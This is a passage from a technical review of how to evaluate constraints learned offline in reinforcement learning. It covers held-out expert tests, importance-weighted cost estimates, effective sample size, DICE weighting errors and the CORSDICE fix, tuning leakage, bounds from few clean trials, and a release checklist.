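Even with the weaker penalty during inference, not every estimate should be trusted. The example with D shows why inference needs a penalty on uncertain values, or a minimum margin over the expert, even when $\beta$ is small. The user then has to choose three settings instead of one, with no true constraint to tune them against. This is a drawback because offline constraint inference is already so sensitive to its settings.

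Current methods support the idea only in part. CF-KKT, by Zhang and colleagues, already separates the two stages. It learns the constraint from noisy simulated rollouts, then trains a policy that favours good logged actions. Zhang and colleagues also tested a change to the inference stage with the policy stage fixed, keeping the top 25% of rollouts instead of every rollout that appeared better than the expert's actions. Violations rose on all five robots, for example from 15.3 to 21.8 per 1,000 steps on BlockedAnt. But if the runs are independent, none of the five differences exceeds 1.4 standard errors. The test also didn't vary caution in the final policy, so it can't show how the two settings interact.

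A direct test would pair each of three policy penalty strengths for inference with each of three for deployment, and add an empty-constraint control at each deployment strength. That makes 12 policies per seed, or 120 per robot with 10 seeds. Zhang and colleagues report 5 to 10 minutes of training per seed on a single GPU. If each policy took about that long, the test would take about 10 to 20 hours per robot.

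## Testing a learned constraint without running it

One can test policy and constraint settings directly by counting violations in a simulator that contains the true constraint. A hospital or the operator of a vehicle fleet has no such simulator, so it must judge a learned constraint from its log. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, since a constraint that fails them needs no further testing.

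### Held-out experts and known violations

The simplest test counts how many steps the constraint rejects in expert trajectories that the learner never saw. An analyst should hold out whole trajectories, because consecutive steps are nearly identical and a random split of steps would put near-copies of the training data into the test. Holding out all trajectories from some drivers or hospital wards is better still.

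A constraint with a low rejection rate can still have a serious problem. If it wrongly rejects one step in 1,000 at random, about 63% of 1,000-step trajectories will contain at least one rejected step. Rejections may also cluster. Suppose emergencies make up 5% of doctors' decisions, and a constraint rejects 1% of all decisions, all of them in emergencies. It then rejects one in five emergency decisions. The analyst should therefore report the rejection rate for each important group as well as overall.

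Testing on held-out expert trajectories can reveal only constraints that forbid too much, because an empty constraint rejects nothing and gets a perfect score. Testing on known violations, such as recorded accidents or trips that a reviewer marked unsafe, can reveal constraints that forbid too little. The constraint should flag at least one step in each violation. If the learner was trained on labelled violations, the test should include a type that was not in the training data.

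False alarms matter too. Suppose 1% of logged steps are violations, and the constraint flags 90% of these and 5% of permitted steps. In 10,000 steps it flags 90 violations and 495 permitted steps, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

A team with no recorded violations can test the learner on a rule the team already knows, such as a site boundary. The team withholds the rule and checks whether the learner recovers it from the log. Success shows that the method can work on this kind of data, but not that it has found the unknown rule.

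### Three questions about one constraint

Papers often merge three questions: whether the constraint's map is right, whether a policy trained with it is safe, and whether it works on a new task. A constraint can do well on one and badly on the others. Suppose that in the four-route example the true rule forbids a2 and b, but the learned constraint forbids a1 and b. The two maps share one of the three cells forbidden in total, so their overlap is 0.33. The agent still takes route C and never breaks the rule, but on a new task whose best route uses a2 and not a1, it breaks the rule on every trip.

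A useless constraint can also produce a safe policy. When Zhang and colleagues trained a constraint on simulated rollouts alone, it rejected every logged transition. Policies trained with it had no violations on the HalfCheetah or the Walker because they achieved almost nothing, with average returns of −3 and −6, compared with 2,338 and 410 for the full method. On BlockedAnt, however, the same kind of constraint led to 163 violations per 1,000 steps.

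Each question needs its own measure, and an offline user has to find a substitute for the usual one.

| Question | Usual measure in a simulator | Substitute with only a log |
|---|---|---|
| Is the map right? | Overlap with the true forbidden region | Reviewers label a random sample of flagged and unflagged steps |
| Is the policy safe? | Violations per trial | Estimated cost from recorded incidents, compared with the empty-constraint control |
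| Does it work on a new task? | Violations after the goal changes | Learn the constraint without one task, then test it on that task's experts |

The last substitute works only if the log covers several tasks. It can show that the constraint allows experts to do an unfamiliar task, but an agent doing that task might still find a forbidden route that no expert took.

### Estimating a policy's cost from the log

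Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform using data from another. The oldest approach is the importance sampling described earlier. Following the definition in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the weight of trajectory $i$ and the estimated cost are

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat J_c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the policy behind the log. If $\pi_b$ is unknown, the analyst has to estimate it from the data.

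If the analyst sets $c$ to the learned cost $\hat c$, a low estimate shows only that the policy obeys the learned constraint, as its training encouraged. Testing the constraint itself requires costs from another source, such as recorded incidents or reviewers' labels.

The weights can also become extreme because they are products. If a policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose each recorded dose in an 18-step hospital record, the trajectory's weight is $2^{18}$, or 262,144. If the policy is half as likely, the weight is about 0.000004. A few trajectories can then determine the whole estimate.

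The effective sample size measures this concentration. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes it as roughly the number of fully informative examples that the log provides for the new policy:

$$n_e=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, $n_e$ is the number of data points. Now suppose that a log has 1,005 transitions, of which 1,000 have a weight of 0.2 and five have a weight of 160. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 128,040, so

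$$n_e=\frac{1{,}000^2}{128{,}040}\approx 7.8 .$$

Five transitions carry 80% of the weight. If the log's only violation is one of these five, the weighted violation rate is 16%, but if it is one of the other 1,000, the rate is 0.02%.

Real evaluations can be worse. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 from 500 trajectories, even with 47% of the stepwise ratios clipped to limit their size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 stroke patients, with a largest weight of about $10^{15}$.

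If a policy always chooses the same action in a given state, any trajectory that departs from it even once gets a weight of zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) warned that, as a result, only a tiny fraction of patient histories may count. A common remedy, described in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is to soften the policy by letting it choose other actions with a small probability. This raises the effective sample size, but the estimate then describes the softened policy instead of the original. With a 10% chance of another action at each of 18 steps, 85% of trajectories would include at least one action that the original policy would never take, and in a safety test those actions could be the dangerous ones.

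The importance weights need checking even when a result is statistically significant. In synthetic tests, *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) found that significance tests alone let through too many false discoveries when the new policy was far from the logging policy. Rejecting evaluations with a small effective sample size helped.

#### Fitting the cost of a fixed policy

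Rhee rejected importance sampling for the stroke data and used fitted Q-evaluation. This method trains a new value function for a fixed policy, and for costs its target is

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

Fitted Q-evaluation replaces the maximum in the Bellman backup with an average over the policy's own actions, so its target doesn't select for the largest errors. It still has to extrapolate wherever the policy takes actions that aren't in the log. Across about 450 training runs, estimates taken directly from the trained policies' value functions were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

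A precise estimate can still be wrong if the outcome is misleading. Rhee's policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 ($p=0.0002$) on a score based on early deterioration and disability after three months. A standard check suggested that only a very strong factor missing from the analysis could account for the gain. But disability after a stroke depends heavily on its severity at admission. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from patients' condition before treatment, the gain fell to 0.0025 ($p=0.29$). An analyst who uses deaths or complications as the cost could make the same mistake, and should repeat the estimate after adjusting for initial severity.

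### When the weights describe the wrong distribution

DICE methods avoid long products of importance weights by estimating occupancy ratios. In principle, the same ratios can be used to estimate both reward and cost. But in 2025, two groups independently found that popular versions of DICE return a ratio other than the occupancy ratio.

The error comes from a change that makes training more stable. The DICE objective depends on the multiplier $\nu$ at both the current state and the next one, and the gradients from the two can conflict. Semi-gradient methods ignore the gradient from the next state and use a separate network, $Q(s,a)$, for the reward plus the discounted next value. As *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves, setting the derivative with respect to $\nu(s)$ to zero then gives, for every logged state,

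$$\sum_a\pi_b(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)=1 .$$

The weights average one in every state, including states that the new policy never reaches. They are therefore action ratios, $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s)$, which correct for how often the new policy takes each action in a state but not for how often it visits that state.

For a cost $c(s)$ that depends only on the state, the consequence is severe:

$$\mathbb E_{\rho^O}[w\,c]=\sum_s\rho^O(s)\,c(s)\sum_a\pi_b(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)=\sum_s\rho^O(s)\,c(s).$$

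The estimate equals the log's average cost, whatever the new policy does. Suppose a trip starts at a fork, where left is safe and right leads to a cell with a cost of 1. Half of the logged trips turn right. A policy that always turns left has a true cost of 0, but its estimated cost is 0.5 per trip because the only action in the right-hand cell has an action ratio of 1. A policy that always turns right has a true cost of 1 but the same estimate. All five hidden rules in the robot benchmark of Zhang and colleagues depend only on the state, as the cost does in this example.

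*An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems with action ratios. They can give positive weight to actions in bad states that a good policy would never visit, and a neural network may then generalise from those actions. Filtering a log by these ratios can also cut trajectories into fragments, leaving some transitions without a next state in the data. Value estimates for the missing states then tend to be too high.

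Designers still have good reasons to use semi-gradients. On one standard Hopper dataset, the semi-gradient version scored 110.4 and the full-gradient version scored 51.3. Full-gradient methods can also give zero weight to every action in a logged state, which leaves the policy undefined there. Action ratios are enough to train a policy by weighted imitation, which requires only a preference among the actions in each state, but it is a mistake to use them to estimate costs.

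#### The CORSDICE repair

CORSDICE, the algorithm in the same paper, keeps the action ratios, written $w(a\mid s)$, and learns the missing state ratios $w(s)$ in a second step. The state ratios must satisfy the flow equation:

$$w(s)\,\rho^O(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}p(s\mid\bar s,\bar a)\,w(\bar s)\,w(\bar a\mid\bar s)\,\rho^O(\bar s,\bar a).$$

At the fork, the always-left policy gives the right turn a weight of zero and never reaches the right-hand cell, so that cell's state ratio is also zero. Multiplying the weight by the state ratio gives the correct cost of 0. In training, CORSDICE alternates between improving the policy and estimating its cost, and raises the penalty on cost whenever the estimate exceeds the budget. An extra network averages over actions and next states before the nonlinear step, because single samples there would bias the result.

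The researchers measured how far estimated returns were from the returns the policies achieved in simulation. The table also includes DualDICE, an earlier method for estimating occupancy ratios.

| Typical error in estimated return | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action ratios only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| Action and state ratios | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |

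The repair cut the error by 70–92%. Like any reweighting method, it still needs a log that covers the states in question.

On a benchmark of 38 constrained tasks, CORSDICE kept its average cost within the limit on every task and performed best on 27. Its average returns in the three task families were 0.40, 0.54 and 0.62, compared with 0.35, 0.49 and 0.45 for imitating the safe trajectories, so part of its performance did not require estimating costs. All the methods were trained on the true costs. With a learned constraint, CORSDICE would accurately estimate how often a policy breaks the learned rule, even if that rule is wrong.

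### Evaluation choices that change the ranking

A fixed cutoff, like the 15% that Zhang and colleagues used for every maze map, makes methods with different score scales comparable, but it can reverse the order of two methods. Suppose a map has 100 cells, 15 of them forbidden. Method X has 12 of the forbidden cells among its 15 highest-scoring cells and method Y has 10, so the fixed cutoff favours X. With their own cutoffs, X forbids all 15 correct cells but also 45 allowed ones, while Y forbids 10 correct cells and only 2 allowed ones.

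| Cutoff | Overlap for X | Overlap for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15% of scores | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Each method's own | 0.25 | 0.59 |

X ranks cells better, but Y gives the more accurate constraint. An offline user, who doesn't know what share of the map is forbidden, has to rely on each method's own cutoff.

The robot experiments confirm that a learned constraint's cutoff can improve while its ranking gets worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method without the optimality conditions. On BlockedHopper, it permitted only 9% of the suboptimal log, although 45% was actually permitted. Removing the loss term that kept expert scores near zero raised the figure to 45%, almost exactly the true share, but lowered the AUC from 0.61 to 0.57.

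Planners can also distort a comparison. In the Zigzag maze, corner-cutting alone put the agent in the forbidden region 6.0% of the time. With learned maps, the agent was there 9.3% of the time for CF-KKT and 20.9% for ICSDICE, a ratio of 2.2. If corner-cutting accounts for 6.0 points in each case, the maps account for 3.3 and 14.9 points, a ratio of 4.5. A test of the constraint should therefore include the true map, or at least a simple map known to be correct.

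#### Tuning with costs that a real user can't see

The most important evaluation choice is often reported in an appendix. For the CORSDICE benchmark, the researchers searched over penalty strengths and reported the highest return among the agents that were safe. They tuned the other methods with the same amount of compute, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But identifying the safe agents required running the candidates in a simulator with the true cost.

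Choosing settings from the test results can make an unreliable method look reliable. If each setting has a 50% chance of producing a safe agent, and the chances are independent, at least one of five settings will succeed 97% of the time. A real user would have to choose a setting without knowing which ones produce safe agents, so DexDICE's 31 safe tasks in the main experiment by Seo and colleagues are more informative than the 36 it reached with settings chosen from the test results.

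Offline hyperparameter selection means choosing settings from the log alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which studies how long buses should wait at stops, trains policies with different settings and ranks them by the average value that their own critics predict. This is convenient but favours policies whose critics overestimate. Rhee cites an earlier comparison in which rankings from fitted Q-evaluation had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking, compared with less than 0.3 for rankings from the policies' own value functions.

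Value estimates don't show whether a learned constraint is right, so constraint learners need a different score. One option is to limit false constraints by discarding every setting that rejects more than, say, 1% of a validation set of expert steps. Among the remaining settings, the score would favour the one that permits the least behaviour with higher reward than the experts', which penalises a constraint that forbids nothing. The score should also ignore behaviour that beats the experts by less than they probably fall short of optimal. The final test needs data that wasn't used to choose the setting.

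### How little ten clean trials prove

Eventually someone has to run the policy. DexDICE's robot trial had 10 clean runs out of 10. If the true chance of a violation in each independent trial is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 10 trials is $(1-p)^{10}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/10}\approx0.26 .$$

Ten trials without a violation are therefore consistent with a violation rate of up to 26%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes 299 such trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

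The comparison with other methods is also uncertain. Several of them succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. If such a method were as reliable as DexDICE, two failures in their combined 20 trials would both fall on that method 24% of the time.

The calculation assumes that trials are independent and resemble later use. Ten runs in the same room on the same afternoon provide little evidence about behaviour in a crowded warehouse. Logged data also provides less evidence than its size suggests, so as a rough guide, the effective sample size can replace the number of trials in the formula. If the 1,005 transitions in the earlier example contained no violations, their effective sample size of 7.8 would still allow a violation rate of about 32% per transition.

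### A release checklist

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist for treatment policies. It includes fitted Q-evaluation, checks for confounding, and a comparison with methods outside reinforcement learning. The checklist comes from a single registry, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere. A team could work through the following list for a learned constraint before letting the policy act.

1. Fix every setting before opening the final test data, and record how many settings the team tried.
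2. Check that the constraint accepts held-out experts, both overall and in each important group.
3. Check that it flags known violations, or that the learner can recover a rule the team already knows.
4. Ask people who do the job to review samples of what the constraint forbids and permits, especially behaviour that would earn more than the experts did.
5. Compare the policy with one trained under an empty constraint.
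6. Estimate the policy's cost from independently recorded incidents, using at least two methods, and report the effective sample size and the largest weight.
7. If the log covers several tasks, leave one out and test the constraint on it.
8. State the highest violation rate that the evidence still allows, and decide whether a supervisor could manage that rate.

Important things can remain unknown even when a constraint passes all eight checks. The log can't show what happens after actions nobody took, how often the new policy will reach unfamiliar states, or how other drivers, patients and staff will respond to it. Conditions may also have changed since the data was collected.

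Supervised deployment can start with the policy making suggestions while a person decides. This shows where the two disagree, but not what the rejected suggestions would have led to. The policy can then act under a supervisor who can stop it. The team should count each safety intervention as a violation unless a review shows it was unnecessary, because otherwise a skilled supervisor will make the policy look safer than it is.
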